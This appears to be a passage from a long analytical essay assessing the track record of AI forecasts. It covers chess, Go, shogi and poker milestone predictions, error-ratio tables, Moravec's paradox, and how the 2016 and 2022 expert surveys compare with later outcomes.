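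The failed predictions are weaker evidence against recent forecasts than they seem. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 of them, which had placed general AI about as many years ahead as the other predictions did, and suggested that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors. But general AI did not exist in 2012, so a forecast could only have failed or not yet come due. Two forecasts can also give the same number of years without making the same mistake. A forecast of twenty years made in 1965 was wrong, but one of 16 to 25 years made in 2010 pointed to 2026–2035, and the AI Futures Project's current forecasts fall mostly inside that range. AI Impacts agrees that forecasts may cluster around twenty years, but found little evidence that a bias causes this.

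### Who the forecasters were

Muehlhauser looked at who made the 65 forecasts in a trimmed version of the same collection. Three groups account for 46 of them, or about 70%. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

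The people who assembled the collection worked with MIRI, which had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, belonged to the futurist circle. Muehlhauser suggests that collectors with contacts among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he came across several that the collection lacked. He therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection.

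The small number of early forecasts matters most for the argument from past hype. Five predictions can't show what AI researchers typically believed in the 1960s, especially when they came from some of the researchers most willing to publish predictions. The 1972 survey is better evidence of what researchers in the field typically believed.

### What forecasters expected of AlphaGo

A dispute about AlphaGo shows how easily even a recent record can be wrong. In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to follow fairly smooth trends. Yudkowsky thought forecasts based on such trends would miss sudden jumps, and gave AlphaGo as an example. He recalled that superforecasters had given the program only a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He had accepted their figure at the time and bet on it.

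A reader of the debate looked up the forecasts on two public forecasting sites for 8 March 2016, the day before the first game. The crowd on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning the match, and the crowd on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters, against an average of 160 for the site's older questions. The final forecast of 98% listed on the same page is not evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won the first two games.

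Yudkowsky replied that anyone can forecast on these sites, and that he had been remembering superforecasters in particular. He linked to a discussion on Good Judgment Open in which a superforecaster put AlphaGo's chances of beating Lee at 10% and later at 5%. The superforecaster reasoned that Lee was a much stronger player than Fan Hui, and that chess programs had needed nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to beating Kasparov, so five months looked far too short for Go. Another participant objected that DeepMind would hardly have offered a million-dollar prize and scheduled the match for March if it expected to lose. The superforecaster was reluctant to infer much from this.

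The link shows that at least one superforecaster was badly wrong because he treated chess as a guide to Go. It doesn't show what superforecasters thought as a group. Others in the discussion gave AlphaGo a chance of 60% or more, and the superforecaster told one of them not to copy his low figure because his own recent scores had been "awful". On Metaculus, a fair number of people chose 20%, but more than four-fifths gave AlphaGo a better chance. Neither side in the dispute produced a separate figure for superforecasters, so Yudkowsky's memory of 20% remains unconfirmed.

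Another reader defended Yudkowsky's argument by suggesting that the surprise may have been real but come earlier, with the news about Fan Hui. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, five weeks before DeepMind's announcement. The crowd's forecast was about 20% at first and 90% when the question closed on 1 March. Overall, the crowd scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

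This is better evidence of surprise, but the question covered only 2016. A person can expect an event soon and still doubt that it will happen within a year. If the chance of success is the same every year, 20% for one year implies even odds within about three years. Someone who expected it to take ten years to reach even odds should have said about 7%. AlphaGo surprised the crowd, but the 20% forecast fits an expected wait of a few years much better than the decade in the usual story.

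A writer can therefore say that the same crowds missed AlphaGo or that they predicted it, depending on whether the writer quotes their forecasts from early January or early March. The crowds also later overestimated AlphaGo, which hardly anyone mentions. After AlphaGo won the first two games, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance, and he won the fourth game.

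The argument about superforecasters matters beyond Go because people cite their forecasts of general AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. Neither one person's bad forecast of a five-game match nor a crowd's good one is much reason to change how far we trust that date.

### A test for a fair sample

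A sample of forecasts is fair evidence about forecasters only if the collector fixed the rule for including them before looking at how they turned out. The rule should specify whose forecasts count, which event they must be about, when they must have been made and where the collector will search. It should also cover how to treat people who said "never" and people who forecast more than once, such as Good, who made four different forecasts between 1959 and 1970. The collector should then include every forecast that fits the rule, however unremarkable.

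A list of forecasts needs a selection rule, even when its compiler means to be fair. *Timelines to transformative AI* started with well-known people, but many had made no prediction in the previous few years, and the predictions from the others leaned heavily one way. To balance the list, it sought out the views of the economist Robin Hanson. The result may be more representative than the first version, but the balance now reflects the compiler's idea of what balanced opinion looks like.

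Surveys give the least selective record of forecasts, because the researcher chooses the people and questions in advance and has to report all the answers. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to predict when AI would manage each task on a fixed list. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the combined forecasts with what had happened, and found six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. Most of the misses were small. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. A writer could accurately cite six examples of hype from that list, or six of undue pessimism. The list covers specific tasks over a few years, so it can't show that the same experts are unbiased about general AI.

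Most of the familiar evidence from games consists of forecasts that were picked out after the outcome was known. People remember Simon's ten-year forecast because it was wrong. Even the more balanced set of Go forecasts, from Hsu, Yamashita, Coulom, Bowling and Levy, is doubtful, because AlphaGo's victory prompted people to look for old predictions about Go. Darren Cook's 1997 poll of computer-Go enthusiasts is much better, since Cook asked everyone the same questions nearly two decades before the answer was known.

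Few writers who argue from past forecasts state a rule for choosing them, but readers can quickly check the selection by looking for forecasts of the same event made at about the same time by people with similar expertise. For example, Coulom forecast ten years, and less than a year later Bowling forecast five at most.

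## Scoring game forecasts by the method that produced them

Coulom and Bowling both gave an opinion about Go. Other people reached their dates by extending a graph of playing strength, betting money or pooling many guesses, and each method may go wrong in its own way. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored a year of his own predictions about AI and found that those based on measured trends had done better than those based on gut feeling or a few experts' enthusiasm. Soon after Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) compared two decades of experts' guesses about chess with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions programs examined per second and one from how much their play improved each year. Comparing several games as well as several methods raises the question of whether errors depend on the forecasting method or on the game.

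### Opinions, bets and a market

Opinions about when a computer would beat the world chess champion became more accurate as the event approached. Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast has an error ratio of 4. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (February 1990) reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be world champion within four years. It took seven, a ratio of 1.8. Simon's second forecast, in 1994, has a ratio of 0.9. Some experts were more pessimistic. At the association's 1984 conference, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top player, and the chess programmer Ken Thompson later recalled having named 2011.

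The best-known bet on computer chess was made in August 1968, at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. After Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy in a game, McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy bet £500, more than half his annual salary, that it wouldn't, and McCarthy and the party's host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. Levy won in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). He then won another bet, with Dan McCracken, covering the next five years. The correct forecast was therefore more than fifteen years, over 1.5 times McCarthy's ten.

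A similar bet on Go came out of Darren Cook's 1997 poll. John Tromp, a Dutch amateur, thought the answers were too optimistic and wondered whether people would still give them with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. In a forum poll before the match, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. Thirteen months later he lost 3–1 to Zen, a stronger program.

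Cook lost the bet, but his forecast was very nearly right. According to computer-go.info, a website that documents matches between people and Go programs, Zen's online rank already suggested that it could beat Tromp in 2009, but its author had said it would not take part. Tromp had also improved between the bet and the match, from 1-kyu, just below the dan ranks that mark strong amateurs, to a strong 2-dan. A program could probably have beaten him at his 1997 strength before the deadline.

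These two bets show what well-informed people disagreed about. They can't show whether betting makes people forecast well or badly, because every bet has a winner and a loser. In both games, the person who bet on the machine expected it to win too soon, which doesn't fit the idea that people always underestimated Go programs.

A betting market combines many people's views into one price. On 20 August 1997, Finney (1997) told an internet mailing list that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online game for betting on future events, gave about a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. Finney took this to mean that they did not expect it soon. To compare the market with the other forecasts, we need the date by which its price implied a 50% chance, which must fall before 2020. That date would be 2014 if the players thought the chance was the same every year, and later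 if they thought it would rise as computers improved. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, inside that range. The New York Times had published Piet Hut's "hundred years" forecast less than a month before Finney's message, so a good forecast was available that same summer.

### Trends and experts' expectations

Levy's successful chess forecast, in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), extrapolated from the measured strength of programs since the 1960s. Thirty years later, in HuffPost, Levy gave the predicted year as 1997, but a 1993 summary of the work gives 1994, so there may have been more than one projection. The error ratio is 1.0 for 1997 and 1.4 for 1994, and either is a good result for a forecast made eleven years ahead.

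*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did the same in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. They plotted the best programs' Elo ratings, a measure of strength based on results against other players, from 1965 onwards. The extended line reached Kasparov's level in 1997. Their forecast was much easier than Levy's because it covered only two years.

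Levy also made forecasts about Go, but not by extending a trend. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and then kept to his date of 2035 for about two decades. He is the only person here with a record in both games, but he changed his method along with the game, so we can't tell from his record whether the game or the method caused his error on Go.

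The evidence for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is second-hand. Van den Herik reported in the *ICGA Journal* in 2002 that experts expected shogi programs to match that year's best chess programs within ten years. Those chess programs were about level with the human champion. By 2012 a shogi program had beaten a former champion, but he was 68. In a 2018 talk, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), the professional Kimura said that the reigning holder of the Meijin title lost to a program in 2017, in games that gave each player five hours. Programs may have been good enough before anyone arranged that match, so reaching the champion's level took somewhere between ten and fifteen years.

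### The forecasts compared

The table also includes two extrapolations for Go, Yamashita's from 2011 and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom from 2014. Each forecast in the table names an event and a date, and gives enough information to calculate at least a rough error ratio. Unless otherwise noted, the event is beating the best human player.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Method | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
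|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Chess | Opinion | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Adams | 1990 | Chess | Opinion | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Simon | 1994 | Chess | Opinion | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Levy | About 1994 | Go | Opinion | 41 | 22 | 0.5 |
| Hut | 1997 | Go | Opinion | 100 | 19 | 0.2 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Go | Opinion | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Go | Opinion | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Go | Opinion | At most 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
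| Shogi experts | 2002 | Shogi: match the best chess programs of 2002 | Informal poll | 10 | 10–15 | 1.0–1.5 |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | Chess: beat Levy | Wager | 10 | More than 15 | Above 1.5 |
| Cook | 1997 | Go: beat Tromp | Wager | 13 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | Go | Betting market | 17–22 | 19 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Levy | 1986 | Chess | Trend | 8 or 11 | 11 | 1.4 or 1.0 |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | Chess | Trend | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
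| Yamashita | 2011 | Go | Trend | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Go | Trend | About 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Some of these people gave a deadline rather than a best guess, and a deadline is wrong only if the event happens after it. Bowling said five years at most, so he was right, and his ratio of 0.2 only measures how much time he had to spare. Simon and Newell also gave a deadline. They presumably thought a computer might win before the ten years were up, so their ratio slightly understates their miss.

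The ratio of actual to forecast wait also depends on when a forecast was stated, even if the predicted date stays the same. If Levy first named 2035 in 1994, the ratio is about 0.5. But he was still naming 2035 in early 2015, when the forecast wait was twenty years and the actual wait was just over one, which gives a ratio of 0.06.

The date of the event is also debatable. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By that standard, Yamashita's ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.5. In chess, Crocker (1997) objected that Deep Blue's team had tuned it to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for a championship match. Crocker would have waited a few more years before declaring that computers had won. Three extra years would barely change Simon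 and Newell's ratio but would raise Russell and Norvig's from 1.0 to 2.5.

### One rank a year

Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated the progress of Go programs, with very different results. Brundage reported in a 2016 post that Yamashita's trend line reached superhuman play after four years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. Go players following the same programs disagreed in a similar way. In 2011, when Zen reached 5-dan on KGS, a popular Go server, one player guessed in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off. Another guessed at least five years in *Provocative Question*, a discussion from about March 2012.

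The disagreement is mostly about how to count ranks. Amateurs rise from 30-kyu to 1-kyu, then from 1-dan to about 7-dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1-dan to 9-dan. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts. Professional ranks are much closer together in strength.

In March 2012 Zen reached 6-dan on KGS. If every rank is an equal step, it had one amateur rank and nine professional ranks left to climb, which would take ten years at one rank a year. Bostrom doesn't show a calculation, but this one gives his answer. If three professional ranks equal one amateur rank, the nine professional ranks count as three steps, and the remaining four steps would take four years at the same rate.

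Handicap games are one way to check which count is better. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that in the same month Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a top professional, first with a five-stone handicap and then, by a wider margin, with four stones. If four or five stones made Zen and Takemiya about equal, a program gaining one stone a year would catch up in 2016 or 2017. Two games against one professional are thin evidence, but unlike counting rank names, they measure the gap directly.

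Even with the right scale, the starting point was uncertain by a year or two. Zen reached 5-dan in fast games about six months before it did in slow ones, according to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). Readers of *Computers are very good at the game of Go* argued about whether a 5-dan on KGS was only a 3-dan by European standards. At one rank a year, a two-rank error moves the date by two years, half the length of Yamashita's forecast.

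Yamashita was also lucky. Brundage notes that progress slowed after 2011, and that anyone who had redone the calculation in about 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Then AlphaGo jumped well ahead of the other programs, partly by using far more computing power. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of Computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, records 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors for AlphaGo's match in October 2015, while the programs at an event eleven months earlier ran on two-core laptops. The slowdown and the jump roughly cancelled out, so Yamashita's date was almost right even though the steady progress he had assumed did not happen.

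### Method or game

The usual story seems to hold when we look only at opinions. The five about Go all have ratios below 1, with a geometric mean of about 0.3, while the three about chess have a geometric mean of 1.8. Trends seem to do better than opinions in both games. Ignoring direction, the typical opinion is wrong by a factor of 2.6 and the typical trend by about 1.7. Sorting the ratios by method and game shows how little data lies behind these comparisons:

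| Method | Chess | Go | Shogi | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 4.0, 1.8, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | None | None |
| Informal poll | None | None | 1.0–1.5 | None |
| Wager | Above 1.5 | 1.1 | None | None |
| Betting market | None | 0.8–1.1 | None | None |
| Trend | 1.4 or 1.0, 1.0 | 1.25, 0.2 | None | None |

Twelve of the twenty cells in the table are empty, and four more hold only one forecast each. A show of hands about Go at a 2012 computing conference also gave too late a date, but the question was worded too loosely for the result to fill one of the gaps. The table excludes the crowd forecasts of AlphaGo's match because they were about who would win in a given week, not how long it would take AI to reach a milestone.

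In the chess column, comparing opinions with trends also mostly means comparing early forecasts with late ones. The two worst forecasts were made in 1957 and 1968, when chess programs were so new that there was hardly any trend to extend. The two extrapolations were made in 1986 and 1995, when forecasters had about twenty or thirty years of ratings to work with and a much shorter period to predict.

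It's fairer to compare forecasts of the same event made at about the same time. Simon's opinion in 1994 and Russell and Norvig's trend in 1995 were both almost exactly right about chess. In 2014, Coulom's opinion and Bostrom's trend both put success at Go about ten years away, and both were wrong by the same factor. In the summer of 1997, the methods gave very different results for Go, with a ratio of 0.2 for Hut and about 1 for the betting market, but Hut's lack of expertise could explain the difference as easily as his method. These pairs give little reason to think a trend beats an informed opinion formed at the same time.

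The difference between the games holds up better under this test. Forecasters were about right on chess two or three years before Deep Blue won, while Coulom and Bostrom still expected a long wait for Go less than two years before AlphaGo won. But all eight forecasts of when a program would beat the best Go players are scored against one match, and all five of the matching chess forecasts are scored against another. If AlphaGo's victory had come in March 2021, Feng-hsiung Hsu's ratio would be 1.4, Bowling's 1.2 and Yamashita's 2.5. Coulom's and Bostrom's predicted dates would still have been too late, but only by a few years. The usual story about Go would look much weaker, even though the forecasts would be the same.

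Brundage's review avoids some of these problems, because one person made all the forecasts in early 2017 and stated a probability for each. The published Brier score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. That score includes a prediction that Brundage had said should not count, and without it the score for the remaining eleven is 0.21.

Three of the eleven forecasts extrapolated trends in how well AI played several dozen Atari video games compared with a professional game tester. All three came true, and together they had a Brier score of 0.12. The other eight, which included forecasts of a superhuman score on *Montezuma's Revenge* and human-level speech recognition, had a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than giving every forecast a 50% probability. Every forecast that failed overestimated progress.

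The apparent strength of this evidence for trends depends on how Brundage judged the results. The two forecasts about the median Atari score came true because of Ape-X, which scored 434% of the human level using far more computing power than earlier systems. The best system with comparable resources scored 223%, short of the 300% that Brundage needed. Marc Bellemare, an Atari expert whom Brundage consulted, thought that none of the three forecasts would have come true with equal computing power. If all three had failed, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than that of the other eight.

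Extrapolating a trend also requires a measure of progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Russell and Norvig's forecast an exception to the generally poor record of AI forecasting, and suggest that other forecasters may have done worse because their targets were less specific than a chess rating. They found no accepted measure of progress towards HLMI. The Go forecasts show that even a measured trend isn't enough, since Yamashita and Bostrom roughly agreed on the rate of progress but still needed to know how much more improvement was required.

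### Forecasts for a whole list of games

Two sets of forecasts avoid the bias of remembering only the striking ones, because each gave an expected level for every game on a list chosen in advance. Victor Allis and colleagues made one in 1990 for the year 2000, and van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) published another for 2010. Tsan-sheng Hsu, a computer scientist in Taiwan (not the Deep Blue engineer), reproduced both in his lecture slides *Games solved* (2013). The levels run from amateur through grandmaster (better than most human players) to world champion, better than the world champion, and solved.

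The forecasts for 2000 were mostly right. Allis and colleagues expected programs to equal the world chess champion and surpass the best players of checkers and Othello, and by 1997 programs had done both. They expected programs to play renju, a relative of five-in-a-row, above champion level, but researchers went further and solved the game in 2000. They also expected awari, an African board game, to be solved by 2000, but researchers didn't solve it until 2002.

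Van den Herik and colleagues expected researchers to solve awari, checkers and Othello by 2010. Researchers solved awari almost at once and checkers in 2007. Othello was still unsolved on the full board in 2013, so the error ratio for that forecast is at least 1.3. The forecast for shogi was grandmaster level, which a program roughly met in 2010 by beating a women's professional.

Both lists correctly predicted that Go programs would play at amateur level. The best programs in 2010 were about 1-dan. The forecast was easy to get right, because "amateur" covers everything from a weak club player to Zen. The lists show no general tendency to predict progress too early for chess-like games or too late for Go, but each covered only ten years, and both end before AlphaGo.

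### Did poker forecasts run late?

There is very little evidence for the common claim that poker, like Go, is a game where machines beat expectations. The table has no dated forecast of a poker milestone, and poker is on neither list. Bowling knew as much about computer poker as anyone, but the forecast people quote from him is about Go.

To show that forecasters expected poker programs to beat professionals later than they did, we would need forecasts from, for example, 2005 that said how many years it would take and specified limit or no-limit betting. Bookmakers' odds on Libratus's 2017 match would not be enough, however long the odds against the program, because odds set shortly before a match show only which side people expected to win it. Someone who thought the program would lose in January might still have expected a better one to win by December.

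The closest game on the lists is bridge, where players also can't see each other's cards. Allis and colleagues expected programs to reach grandmaster level by 2000. Van den Herik and colleagues predicted that level for 2010, which suggests that programs had not reached it by 2000. If experts judged other card games as they judged bridge, they were more likely to expect success too early than too late.

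## Which tasks were expected to fall first

Forecasters can misjudge the order of milestones as well as their dates. The order matters because many people expect AI to master games first and general work last. If they are right, a game that people still win suggests that general AI is far away. Most forecasts about chess, Go and poker can't be used to test this idea, because each covered a single game. But in a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would master games, school essays, mathematics and household chores. Enough has happened since to compare the order they expected with the actual one.

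### Moravec's paradox

The best-known claim about which tasks computers would master first comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up a piece is harder than choosing a move.

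Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had roughly a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, so people do both very well without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec believed that people had not yet mastered it. It therefore feels difficult to us even though it isn't difficult in itself.

People now use the paradox more loosely. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes two claims. The first, which is probably close to what Moravec meant, is that reasoning takes little computing power while perception and movement take a great deal. The second is that tasks that are hard for people are generally easy for computers, and vice versa. The essay attributes the second claim to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

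The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar objection in more detail in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has tested the paradox by rating a sample of tasks for difficulty to people and to machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss these tasks because they find the easy ones trivial and the hard ones hopeless. They prefer tasks that people manage and machines don't yet, such as playing football, or tasks where machines can help people a lot, such as searching the web. Within that selection, tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines and vice versa, even if tasks in general show no such pattern.

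Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks, but such programs failed in less tidy settings. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which may rest on the same evolutionarily old abilities that Moravec contrasted with reasoning. Computer vision is another problem for the paradox. It was a standard example of a hard task for machines until deep learning greatly improved object recognition in about 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

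Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task has fixed rules and whether an AI can get fast, accurate feedback on its attempts. In January 2026 he said that reasoning in open-ended domains such as law and scientific research was still very much unsolved. AI has improved very quickly at mathematics since then. That progress fits his point about feedback, because a computer can check a formal proof, but it makes his view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth much harder to defend.

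To fairly test any claim about the order in which AI would master tasks, we need a list fixed in advance. The 2016 survey provides one, although its tasks aren't a random sample. The organisers developed their questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, so the list probably leans towards tasks those researchers found interesting.

### The order researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. Each respondent saw four of 32 narrow tasks, chosen at random, and estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Between 24 and 52 people answered about each task.

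AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median number of years until respondents gave AI even odds of being able to do each of 32 tasks. The median was three years for winning the World Series of Poker, four for beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and five for beating the best StarCraft II players. Seven tasks had a median of five years or less, and four of those were games. Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant had a median of 5.5 years. Two mathematical tasks had the longest medians, with 35 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, and 50 for routinely finding and proving theorems worthy of a top journal.

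The researchers expected robots to fold laundry decades before computers did serious mathematics, the opposite of what Moravec's paradox implies. The order in the middle of the list means much less, because fifteen tasks had a median of exactly ten years, including tasks as different as outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres and writing a hit song. Ten years may have been a convenient answer for anything that sounded neither easy nor very hard.

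Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023 and judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible. The experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). To test the order separately, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, so that laundry might get the dates for poker, and the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

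The comparison overstates the experts' knowledge because Levermore tried only one shuffle, an unlucky one. With the same judgments and rounding, the average score over every possible shuffle is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real order. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. On the other hand, Levermore's rounding put the experts at a disadvantage. If they gave a task a 10% chance by 2019 and 50% by 2026, he used 10% for all the years in between, so a finer calculation might find more skill.

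One judgment can also change the result noticeably. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks, StarCraft and explaining an AI's moves in a computer game. Only the second task affected the score, because the experts' forecast for StarCraft had been rounded to 50%, which scores the same whether or not the event happens.

The clearest pattern in the results is that AI did worse on games than on other tasks, relative to the forecasts. Of the seven tasks that experts expected within five years, three were not games: grouping images of unfamiliar objects, sorting very long lists and answering simple factual questions. Levermore judged that by early 2023 AI could do all three but had mastered only one of the four games, poker. AI could also do six of the tasks with ten-year medians, and none of those six was a game. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed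 faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

### Two dates for poker

The 2016 survey includes a forecast for poker with a date, which arguments about poker usually lack. People cite two dates for it, 2019 and mid-2021, and both come from the survey.

Survey respondents answered one of two versions of the questions. Half gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median for a 50% chance at poker was three years, which gives 2019. The other half estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median for ten years was 70%. These answers conflict, because the first group expected the chance to reach 90% after only five and a half years. AI Impacts found the same pattern for most of the tasks, with people expecting later success when they estimated a probability than when they gave a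 number of years.

The 2021 date uses both halves. It comes from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who ran a follow-up survey in 2019 and published it as *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They also reanalysed the 2016 answers in three steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the chance of success rises over time. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, define each curve.
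2. They took the median shape and the median scale across all the respondents.
3. They drew the curve with those two values and found where it reached 50%, which was in mid-2021.

Grace and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curves but combined them by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, which gives 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020. Zhang and colleagues instead used the medians of the curves' parameters, because earlier research had found that this method gives more accurate forecasts and depends less on a few extreme answers.

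Pluribus's victory over professional poker players was reported in July 2019, about 3.1 years after the survey. The error ratio is therefore 1.0 for the simple median, 0.9 for Grace and colleagues' method and 0.6 for Zhang and colleagues'. These ratios differ only because they are calculated differently. The experts' forecast was either right or about two years too late, and none of the ratios suggests that poker took them badly by surprise.

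The choice of method matters even more for the Atari task, which was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without built-in knowledge of any particular game. The simple median is 2026, while Zhang and colleagues' method gives late 2033.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put almost identical questions to a new group of researchers between June and August 2022. In Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander compared their answers with events up to June 2023 and found a much worse record than in 2016. Nine tasks had been achieved, all earlier than the new panel's median forecast, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

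Some of these tasks had been achieved before the survey began. Pluribus had won at poker three years earlier, but the panel's median for poker was 2027. AI could already write simple sorting programs in 2021, but the panel expected that in 2025. Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so took the questions to mean something harder. Alexander checked this with five other tasks, which ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. That assumption can't explain these errors, because AI had not yet achieved the tasks when the panel answered.

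The panel also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the panel expected tasks and which ones AI had managed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The panel again expected Angry Birds first, but AI had still not managed it.

Half of the 32 tasks had the same median, 2027, however, so there was little order to test. As in 2016, the panel seems to have had one stock answer for tasks of middling difficulty, though it was now five years instead of ten. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and give much the same number whenever someone asks. The median shift in predicted dates between the two surveys was three years, compared with six if people had done only that and zero if they had kept their original dates.

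Alexander's test also came too early to count the 2022 panel's best correction. Researchers were slow to notice what AI had just achieved, but they did see that their earlier forecasts for mathematics were much too late. The 2016 group expected AI to achieve a top Putnam score in 2051, while the 2022 panel expected it in 2027. The forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar change in 2019, when their respondents gave a date for the Putnam task 29 years earlier than the 2016 group's.

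### The forecasts in December 2026

AI has now achieved the two mathematical tasks at the far end of the 2016 list of forecasts. For each task, the table shows the simple median date given by half of the respondents, the chance the other half gave to success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, and the latest dated status.

| Type | Task | Median date | Chance within ten years | Status | Error ratio |
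|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Met, July 2019 | 1.0 |
| Game | Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Not met in June 2023 | At least 1.75 |
| Game | Beat the best at StarCraft II | 2021 | 70% | Not met in June 2023 | At least 1.4 |
| Game | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Met, March 2020 (disputed) | 0.4 |
| Language | Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Met, 2022 | 1.2 |
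| Language | Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Met, 2023 | 1.0 |
| Language | Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | Met, 2022 | 0.6 |
| Physical | Fold laundry like a shop assistant | 2021–22 | 55% | Not met in June 2023 | At least 1.3 |
| Physical | Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 57.5% | Not met in June 2023 | Unclear |
| Physical | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | Not met in June 2023 | Unclear |
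| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | Met by July 2026 | At most 0.3 |
| Mathematics | Find and prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 5% | Met by August 2026 | At most 0.2 |

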